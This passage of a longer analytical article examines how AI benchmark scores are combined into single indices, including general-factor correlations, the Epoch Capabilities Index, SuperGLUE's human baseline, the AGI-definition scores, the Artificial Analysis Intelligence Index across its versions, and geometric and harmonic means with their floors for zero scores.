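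If benchmarks order models alike, the choice of scoring rule hardly affects the ranking, which is a good argument for a single score. In the three-model table, B beats C on every benchmark, so it stays ahead under a mean with any positive weights, under win rates, and under any rescaling that keeps higher raw scores higher. On real leaderboards, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

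Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 language models on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.73. A general factor, one underlying dimension that all the tests partly reflect, accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in scores. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in human intelligence tests since 1904. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence. A general factor is a statistical summary and doesn't have to correspond to a single ability inside the models.

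Later studies found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 12 benchmarks from the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with complete results, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first *principal component*, which is the weighted sum of standardized scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, accounted for 79 percent of that variation.

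Zhu also left out one benchmark at a time and tested how well a model's scores on the others predicted its score on that one. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the others explained 77 percent of the variation, while describing each model on three dimensions explained 81 percent. This small improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the simple average predicted better. An average therefore keeps most of the information in this table, but probably not all of it.

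The research group Epoch AI has built a score on this shared variation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a single scale of general capability, even when they were released so far apart that they have few informative benchmarks in common. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of its curve. On a saturated benchmark, the leading models are on the flat top of the curve, where even a large difference in capability barely changes the expected score. The index can therefore get its information about those models from harder benchmarks.

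Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks and whose predictions match the models' actual scores well. In a related analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73. The index is still compensatory, because a model that scores above its predicted score on one benchmark and below it on another can get the same index value as a model that matches both predictions. The index also can't always separate models with similar values. For three models from late 2024 and early 2025, the estimates are 142.7 for o1, 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 147.1 for o3, and Gemini's 90 percent interval overlaps with those of the other two.

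Benchmarks agree partly because researchers compare old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting every score for release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty interval for the drop includes zero. Model size has a similar effect. Zhu cites an analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard in which adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

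Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are. Zhu lists studies that found one, three and eight. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to researchers comparing different sets of models and using sets of benchmarks that are too narrow.

High correlations between rankings can also hide changes that matter to someone choosing a model. In another study that Zhu mentions, removing benchmarks suspected of contamination produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.998 with the original, which is strong evidence that the overall order survived. But if the first model in a list of 100 swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on to the end, the rank correlation between the old and new lists would be above 0.999, even though every model had moved and the list had a new leader.

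### Have reasoning models weakened the agreement?

Benchmarks may agree less as developers specialize. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided language models into periods by release date and analyzed their scores on MMLU, the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and the programming benchmark HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
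| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 percent as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, with some better at deep search and others at broad recall.

The evidence for this is limited. Krakauer calls the results preliminary and acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second dimension. With only four models, the first component would account for about 60 percent of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, because so few models can't vary in many independent ways. As Krakauer added models one by one to the joint analysis, the first component's share never fell below 90 percent and ended at 93.

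Saturation could also cause such a fall, even without specialization. Krakauer's fitted curve for MMLU levels off at 94 percent, and several leading models were already close to that. As scores bunch near the maximum, noise makes up more of the differences between them, and there is no reason to expect noise on one benchmark to match noise on another.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the original four plus the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of this follows from the arithmetic, because all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the component. Each model's five remainders must therefore add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to around −0.25. The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. The correlation was still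 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, but it was −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Among models of similar overall strength, those that did better at grade-school math tended to do worse at graduate-level science.

### Where reversals are likely

Benchmarks can be correlated even though rankings are unstable, because the evidence for each mostly concerns different comparisons. Benchmarks rank models similarly when the models range widely in general capability, but less similarly among the top models, which differ much less.

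A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of *r* across a whole list, and the leaders' scores on one of them are only *u* times as spread out as everyone's. If the relationship between the benchmarks is otherwise the same throughout the list, their correlation among the leaders is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With Zhu's average of 0.79 for *r* and a quarter of the original spread, *r*′ is 0.31. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two benchmarks would rank 21 percent of pairs in opposite orders across the whole list, but 40 percent among the leaders. This may be one reason Zhang and Hardt found such high diversity on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they kept only the top 100 of several thousand models. They point to the leaderboard's varied tasks and to how easy it is to submit a model.

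In the ImpactBench results on avoiding harm, only models with close scores swapped places when the scoring rule changed. The ten models form 45 pairs. When every conversation had equal weight, the two models' scores were within 2.7 points of each other in six pairs. Four of those six pairs swapped places when every benchmark had equal weight instead, and none of the other 39 pairs swapped.

But a small gap between total scores isn't enough to make a ranking change. Rofin and colleagues found that rankings on VALUE were more stable than on GLUE or SuperGLUE, even though the systems on VALUE had very similar scores. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each leads on at least one benchmark, as A and B do. Buyers often have to choose between models like these, released around the same time with similar totals but different strengths.

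## Which claims of AI progress have rested on averages?

Averages also serve to compare new models with old ones, or with people. If a new model has a higher average, its gains outweigh its losses, but the average doesn't show which abilities improved. For benchmarks with weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … , *w*ₘ that add up to 1, the change in the total is

Δ*M* = *w*₁Δ*x*₁ + *w*₂Δ*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘΔ*x*ₘ

where Δ*x* is the change in the score on one benchmark. With equal weights, the change in the mean is the mean of the changes. A rise is therefore compatible with no change, or even a fall, in any one ability.

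Each term in the formula is one benchmark's contribution, so anyone with the separate scores can calculate how much of a gain came from each benchmark. The same method works for the gap between a model and a human baseline.

### SuperGLUE and the human baseline

*SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a set of eight language tasks on which systems based on BERT, a Google language model, trailed people by nearly 20 points. Less than two years later, in January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa averaged 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8. Many people concluded from results like this that AI had become superhuman at understanding language.

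Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined that conclusion (NLU is natural language understanding). They compared the human scores with those of the five best systems on the leaderboard at the time. These are the results for the top system, Vega v2:

| Task | What it tests | Humans | Vega v2 | Vega's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
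| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.5 | 1.5 |
| CB | whether a text commits its author to a claim | 95.8 | 98.6 | 2.8 |
| COPA | choosing the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 99.4 | −0.6 |
| MultiRC | questions that draw on several sentences | 81.8 | 88.2 | 6.4 |
| ReCoRD | filling gaps in news stories | 91.7 | 94.4 | 2.7 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 | 2.4 |
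| WiC | whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.4 | −2.6 |
| WSC | what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 | −1.4 |
| Mean | | 91.5 | 92.9 | 1.4 |

The official averages differ slightly from these means because the leaderboard also counts a second metric on some tasks.

Vega v2 scored higher than people on average but lower on three of the eight tasks. The other four systems also scored below people on those three tasks. On a separate diagnostic set that covers many kinds of inference, those four scored 68 to 73, compared with 77 for people. Vega v2 scored −0.4 on that set, where guessing gets about zero, possibly because of a faulty submission. That score didn't affect its ranking because the official average leaves out the diagnostic sets.

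Vega's leads and deficits add up to a net lead of 11.2 points. MultiRC accounts for more than half of that, and its human score is one of the least reliable. Four people answered the questions for undisclosed pay, and their combined answers were wrong 18.2 percent of the time on what were effectively yes-or-no judgments. On ReCoRD, the workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered the human scores. Without MultiRC and ReCoRD, which together account for 9.1 of the 11.2 points, Vega's average lead would be about a third of a point.

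The comparison was uneven in other ways too. Systems took the full test on every task, but people answered only a small sample on most tasks (3 percent of the questions for BoolQ). Most of the human scores come from a majority vote among several workers, while the WiC score is an average of individual results. Some official answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage says shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key gives "true" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A system can learn patterns in the training data that lead it to such an answer, whereas a careful human reader will be marked wrong.

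The small samples also weaken the evidence that people were still ahead on some tasks. The perfect human scores on COPA and WSC come from 100 questions each, and people with a true success rate of 98 percent would get all 100 right about one time in eight. On WiC, the human score has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, which is about how far Vega trailed the human score.

The averages therefore supported only the claim that systems trained specifically for these tasks had caught up with paid annotators on these tests. They didn't show that the same systems understood language better than people in general, or that other systems could do equally well without such training. When other researchers tested ChatGPT without task-specific training, it scored 58.0 on COPA and 64.6 on WiC.

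Leading models have since mastered short reading tests of this kind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. Evaluators now set much harder reading tasks. GDP.pdf, a test in the index published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. A model gets credit only if its answer meets every criterion, and in October 2026 the best model did so 33 percent of the time.

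### From 27 to 57 percent of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They turn this into a score by taking ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence, and giving each a weight of 10 percent. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. (Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which rescores the same abilities with stricter means, gives 58 for GPT-5, but the ten scores in the current table add up to 57.)

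Hendrycks and colleagues present the two totals as evidence of both rapid progress and a substantial remaining gap. Here is the 30-point gain split by ability, with each ability scored out of 10:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 | algebra, geometry, probability, calculus |
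| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | speech recognition, synthesized voice |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 | spelling, long documents, proofreading |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | perceiving and generating images and video |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | visual and cross-modal tasks |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | culture |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
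| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 | |

Reasoning and mathematics contributed 13 points. Tasks involving images and sound contributed another 12: 6 for auditory processing, 4 for visual processing and 2 for working memory. GPT-4 scored zero on all of the image and sound tasks, so two fifths of the gain reflects kinds of input and output that it couldn't handle in this assessment.

Three abilities contributed nothing to the difference between the two models' scores. Neither model could store new information from one conversation to the next. On retrieving information, both got 4 of the 6 points for recalling ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). On speed, both got points only for reading, writing and simple arithmetic.

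An ability can change without its score changing, because the scale is coarse. Both models got full marks for working memory with text, for example, although GPT-5 handled long inputs better. That improvement appears under reading instead. A model could also hallucinate less often without gaining a point.

The split also means that forecasts based on the total can mislead. The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and at that rate it would reach 100 percent in 2028. But if the three unchanged abilities stayed where they were, perfect scores on the other seven would bring the total to only 77. The other 23 points would have to come from long-term memory and speed, where there was no upward trend between the two models to extend. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year, partly because developers had yet to solve hallucination and continual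 learning.

"A Definition of AGI" warns that a simple sum of its ten scores "can obscure critical failures in bottleneck capabilities". For example, because the scores are weighted equally, a system with a zero for long-term memory storage could still total as much as 90 percent, yet it would have a kind of amnesia. The paper compares intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts and recommends publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

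This advice fits their reason for testing abilities separately. AI developers often work around a missing ability by using another one. For example, they may feed a model a very long record of past work because it can't remember that work. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. They designed their tests so that workarounds wouldn't hide missing abilities. However, adding up the results lets strengths offset weaknesses in a similar way, since GPT-5's new points for hearing and speech count as much as points for memory would.

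The weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. If long-term memory storage had a weight of 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 21 and GPT-5 would score 44. The gain would shrink from 30 points to 23.

Researchers still use the original scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) groups the ten abilities into two dimensions and takes its scores from the 2025 table instead of testing a newer model. Updating the table takes considerable work because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for people to grade and don't supply an automatic test. The zeros they gave GPT-5 in 2025 aren't evidence about the models of late 2026.

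### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis describes it as a synthesis of overall language-model intelligence, with the caveat that it may not suit every use. The current series, version 5, began on October 27, 2026. The table shows the weights and the best scores at launch:

| Category | Test | What models do | Weight | Best score at launch |
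|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | complete business projects that span several weeks | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1812 Elo |
| | AutomationBench-AA | carry out workflows across business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | answer questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | change code in real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
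| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete tasks on a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | run scientific workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | recall facts without guessing | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| | HLE-Diamond | answer expert-level questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

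The Elo figure is a rating based on comparisons between models. To include it in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. AA-Omniscience is weighted at 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for not giving a wrong answer when the model can't give the right one.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at launch with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Between them, five other models came first on six of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored only 46 on the index, partly because it got 34 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science and 37 percent on HLE-Diamond.

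The weights imply trade-offs that a user might not accept. If a model's hallucination rate rose from 10 to 70 percent, its index would fall by 3 points, and a 20-point gain on FrontierCode would offset that. Small differences between totals may also depend on a few tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, or about three of the benchmark's 70 tasks. That lead contributes 0.6 points to the index, more than half the gap between the two models' totals.

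Artificial Analysis keeps the index informative by replacing tests that leading models have mastered, as Hugging Face did once with the Open LLM Leaderboard. It has done so repeatedly in 2026:

- In January, it removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, which, as VentureBeat reported, AI companies had long cited in their marketing.
- In June, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough.
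- In September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, as saturated.
- In October, it removed three more tests and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions.

The index also removes easy questions from tests it keeps. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but it uses only 40 of them, because seven leading models solved the other 30 in all five attempts. A model that always solves those 30 and gets 72 percent on the rest would score 84 percent on the full set.

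None of the ten tests in the January version of the index remains in its original form. Changing the tests also changes which abilities raise a model's score. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight in June, at 20 percent. Its weight fell to 10 percent in September and to zero in October. Artificial Analysis reported in April that Grok 4.3's largest gain over its predecessor was on GDPval-AA, which no longer counts toward the index.

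### A drop that wasn't a decline

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63, according to Artificial Analysis. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A chart that joined the two numbers would suggest that the best AI had become worse, but the tests had changed in between. Several models have published scores under more than one version:

| Model | Version 4.1, June and July | Version 4.3, September | Version 5, October |
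|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |

To interpret a change between versions, split it in two. One part is the difference between the new and old models on the new version. The other is the difference between the old model's scores on the two versions. In July, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 under version 4.3, which looks like a loss of 6 points for OpenAI. But Sol itself scored only 47 under version 4.3:

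53 − 59 = (53 − 47) + (47 − 59) = 6 − 12 = −6

On the same tests, the newer model scored 6 points higher than the older one. The change of version lowered the older model's score by 12 points, twice the real gain.

Adding 12 points to every later score wouldn't correct the trend, because Claude Fable 5 lost only 10 points between the same two versions. Its lead over Sol therefore grew from 1 point to 3 without either model improving. Astra's lead over Sol also grew, from 4 points under version 4.2 to 6 under version 4.3.

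The same problem affects claims about who is catching up. The gap between the best open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download, and the overall leader was 3 points under version 4.3 and 12 under version 5. The second figure is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. Because the tests and how much each one counted both changed between versions, the two gaps don't show that open models fell 9 points further behind, though the new tests may have exposed a weakness that the old ones missed.

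Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, handles this by storing each model's scores separately for each version, which leaves many blanks. On November 2, only 15 of the 87 models that Raschka had matched to the index had a total under version 5. The blogger datamager, who reanalyzed the firm's data across version changes, calls the resets deliberate but argues that raw benchmark scores can't be compared over time.

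Artificial Analysis launched a separate tool, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 to track capability on one continuous scale. Epoch AI also tries to solve this problem with an index that estimates capability and benchmark difficulty together. The Intelligence Index remains useful for comparing models tested under the same version, if the user accepts its weights.

### When progress looks too slow

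Keeping the same tests avoids breaks in the series but understates progress, because real improvements add less and less to the average as more benchmarks saturate.

Suppose the developers of model B in the three-model table release a new version every year that makes half as many errors on every benchmark as the last one. The mean would rise like this:

| Year | Mean on S1, S2 and S3 | Mean on U1 and U2 | Mean accuracy | Yearly gain |
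|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3 | 49.5 | 77.6 | – |
| 1 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 2.8 |

The error rate halves every year, but a chart of mean accuracy levels off. In the first year, the mean on U1 and U2 rises by 25 points, but the saturated benchmarks limit the rise in the mean on all five to 11. GPT-4's general knowledge score is a real example of this limit. It was already 8 out of 10, so a perfect score could have added only 2 points to GPT-5's total.

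The change from version 4.3 to version 5 of the Intelligence Index suggests how much such limits can matter. Users can run GPT-6.1 Sol at several effort levels, which control how much work it does on each task. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised its index by 10 points under version 4.3 and by 20 under version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the increase was 20 points under version 4.3 and 29 under version 5. One likely reason is that the new tests leave more room for scores to rise, though they may also include more of the long tasks on which extra effort helps.

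## Do geometric and harmonic means repair the average?

A designer who finds the plain average too forgiving can keep a single number and change the kind of mean. The geometric mean and the harmonic mean both make a low score harder to offset. They belong to a family called *power means*. For *m* scores and an exponent *p*, the formula is

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₘᵖ) / *m*)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1 this is the plain average. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which Fleming and Wallace recommended for computer benchmarks. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Lowering *p* reduces the result for a model with uneven scores but doesn't change it for a model with the same score on every benchmark.

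### The price of a weak score

Except in the plain average, the trade-off rate depends on the scores. Raising a score of *s* by a tiny amount changes the sum inside the brackets by *ps*^(*p*−1) times that amount, and raising a score of *t* changes it by *pt*^(*p*−1) times that amount. Dividing one by the other gives the rate:

one point at score *s* is worth (*t*/*s*)^(1−*p*) points at score *t*

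In the three-model table, A scores 20 on U2 and 97 on S1. One point on U2 is therefore worth this many points on S1:

| *p* | Mean | Points on S1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 1 |
| 0.5 | – | 2.2 |
| 0 | geometric | 4.85 |
| −1 | harmonic | 23.5 |

These rates are exact only for very small changes, but one-point gains give similar results. A one-point gain on U2 raises A's geometric mean by 0.63, and a one-point gain on S1 raises it by 0.13.

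Here are the three models under each mean:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 77.6 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 41 |
| A | 74.7 | 64.7 | 51.5 | 20 |
| C | 69.8 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 30 |

B ranks first throughout. C overtakes A when *p* falls to about −0.67, because A's 20 on U2 is the lowest score in the table. A's small leads on the saturated benchmarks count for even less than under the plain average, so these means avoid the main fault of win rates. But those benchmarks still inflate the overall scores. Without them, A's harmonic mean would be 30 instead of 52.

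Under geometric and harmonic means, high scores can still offset a low one, but they have to be higher than under the plain average. Under the plain average, a model that scores 76 on four benchmarks and 50 on a critical fifth beats a model that scores 70 on all five. It loses under the geometric mean, with 69.9, and the harmonic mean, with 68.8. But if its four high scores rise to 78, it wins under both, with 71.4 and 70.1. A single failure also counts for less when there are many benchmarks. A model that scored 90 in 56 of MMLU's subjects and 20 in the remaining one would have a harmonic mean of 84.8.

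### What the two means measure

Like the plain average, both means have a concrete meaning when the scores are success rates.

The geometric mean suits the five-step job, which fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, it is the fifth root of the completion rate, so ranking models by either gives the same order. B's geometric mean of 73.4 percent, raised to the fifth power, gives the 21 percent completion rate found earlier.

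The harmonic mean suits a user who can tell when an attempt has failed and keeps trying until one succeeds. A model with a success rate of *x* needs 1/*x* attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. To get one success on each of the five tasks, B needs an average of 7.3 attempts, C needs 9.4 and A needs 9.7. The harmonic mean is five divided by each model's total, so it puts C ahead of A because C needs fewer attempts, which such a user would care about.

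Neither reading makes one exponent right for every leaderboard. Under both, a score of zero also means that the model always fails at that task, so retrying won't help.

### GPT-5 under a range of exponents

Fourati objects to the plain average that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their ten abilities. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate competence in every essential ability. In support, Fourati notes that complex engineered systems are often limited by their weakest component, and that limits on working memory or processing speed can constrain people's reasoning and learning.

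Fourati also cites the positive correlations between human abilities. These are weaker support. People who are stronger in one ability tend to be stronger in others, but we can't infer from this what happens to a system that lacks one.

Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

score = ½ ∫ *M*ₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

This is the area under the curve of *M*ₚ, divided by the width of the range. Fourati rejects the minimum as a score because it changes only when the weakest ability improves, and finds that the harmonic mean alone can collapse toward zero for uneven models. These are the published results, in percent:

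| Model | Arithmetic | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's total falls by more than half, mainly because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. The new measure lowers both models' scores, but GPT-5 still scores more than three times as high as GPT-4. Fourati recommends publishing the plain average alongside the new score and says no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

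### What should replace a zero?

A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, yet GPT-5's published geometric mean is 16. The difference comes from a small positive number, called a floor, that Fourati puts in place of any score below it. The floor is one millionth of the full scale, or 0.0001 points out of 100. (The main formula is written for scores from 0 to 100 and sets the floor at 0.000001, which would give GPT-5 about 10. The published 16 matches scores written as fractions of 1.)

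Fourati describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor. But nobody measured GPT-5's memory to a millionth of the full scale. Hendrycks and colleagues gave whole points out of ten for each ability, so their smallest step is 10 points on a scale of 100. Recalculating from the scores that Fourati used, which include 50 for GPT-5's working memory where the current table has 40, shows how much the floor matters:

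| Floor, in points out of 100 | GPT-4, geometric | GPT-5, geometric | GPT-5, average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 31 | 29 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 39 | 36 |

All three floors are too small for the tests to detect, yet GPT-5's geometric mean more than doubles from the first floor to the last, and its lead over GPT-4 shrinks from a factor of about 67 to about 4. Averaging over exponents reduces the problem, since the floor hardly matters when *p* is well above 0, but the final score still rises from 24 to 36.

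Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its plain average would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean, with the published floor, would rise from 16 to 55. Fourati presents this as evidence that modest gains in the weakest ability can greatly improve the overall score. But about 24 of those 39 points come from raising the memory score from the floor to 1, so the size of the increase depends mostly on how far below 1 the floor is set.

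The same thing happens inside the ten abilities. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's score of 70 for on-the-spot reasoning as an unweighted geometric mean of its five parts and gets about 5, because GPT-5 scored zero on adapting to unstated rules. Fourati treats such falls as signs that the published ability scores are inflated, and calls the overall 24 percent an upper bound. But much of the fall in the reasoning score again comes from how low the floor is set, since a floor of one point would give 35.

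### Tiny differences near the bottom

Win rates and min–max rescaling exaggerate tiny differences near the top of a scale. Geometric and harmonic means exaggerate them near the bottom, even when there are no zeros. Fourati's second test shows this with 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. The means below follow from the scores Fourati lists:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
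|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads under every mean, and Fourati gives it 67 percent on the combined measure. Its lead grows as *p* falls because it had no very low scores. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, it scored 23.4, while none of the others scored above 1.6.

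GPT-5.1 ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5 by arithmetic mean but below it by geometric mean. This is mainly because of ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find its way around a computer screen, and on which Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would have the higher geometric mean, 46.2 to 42.7. Someone who wants a model to operate a computer would probably welcome the reversal, since a score of 3.5 suggests a serious weakness.

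Claude scored 1.6 on MathArena Apex and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0. Only the ratio counts in a geometric mean, so this gap of 0.6 points has the same effect as a gap between 80 and 50 on another benchmark. In the harmonic mean, Apex alone supplies more than 60 percent of the sum of reciprocals for both models, so a small difference between two near-zero scores affects the result more than most of the models' high scores do.

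A benchmark that uses a harmonic mean for its headline score has the same difficulty. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) consists of 23 reasoning tasks, harder replacements for those in BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers wanted to reward models that reason well across the board, and considered ordinary averages too easily distorted by excellent results on a few tasks. To deal with zeros, they add 1 to every accuracy before taking the harmonic mean. Here are two of the models, with the plain average calculated from the published task scores:

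| Model | Plain average | Published harmonic mean | Harmonic mean after adding 10 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 35.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 9.8 | 25.4 |

R1 falls behind Flash under the published rule, mainly because it scored zero on two tasks, tracking the properties of a large collection of objects and finding meeting times in several calendars. Flash could hardly do these tasks either, scoring 1.5 and 0.5. If R1 had scored 1.5 on both, its harmonic mean would have been 10.6 and it would have stayed ahead.

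Kazemi and colleagues found that when models scored below chance, their output had mostly run on and degenerated before they gave an extractable answer. A zero in such a case may reflect the length of a model's output more than its reasoning. It is still a failure for a user who needs an answer, but that user has little reason to prefer a model that fails 98.5 percent of the time to one that always fails.

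### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports the new measure by comparing it with independent tests. One is ARC-AGI-2, whose visual puzzles require a system to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-5 scored about 10 percent at its high setting, and GPT-5 Pro about 18 percent. Fourati notes that the combined score of 24 is much closer to these results than the plain average of 58.

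That agreement covers only one family of models, and there is no reason a percentage of solved puzzles should equal a percentage of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the kind of reasoning ARC-AGI measures as on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 70 on that ability. A low ARC-AGI-2 result might therefore mean that 70 was too high, but it can't show how to combine that score with the other nine. The agreement also depends on the floor. With a floor of one point, the combined score would be 36, twice GPT-5 Pro's result.

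AI systems have since become much better at these puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6 percent. The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85 percent and the winner reached 91.25 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours without internet access. In that entry, separate agents write and test small programs that transform the puzzles, and another agent revises their answers.

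A system designed for these puzzles can score around 90 percent without having 90 percent of an educated adult's abilities. The match with GPT-5's combined score held for a few results in 2025 and doesn't provide a general way to calibrate the measure.

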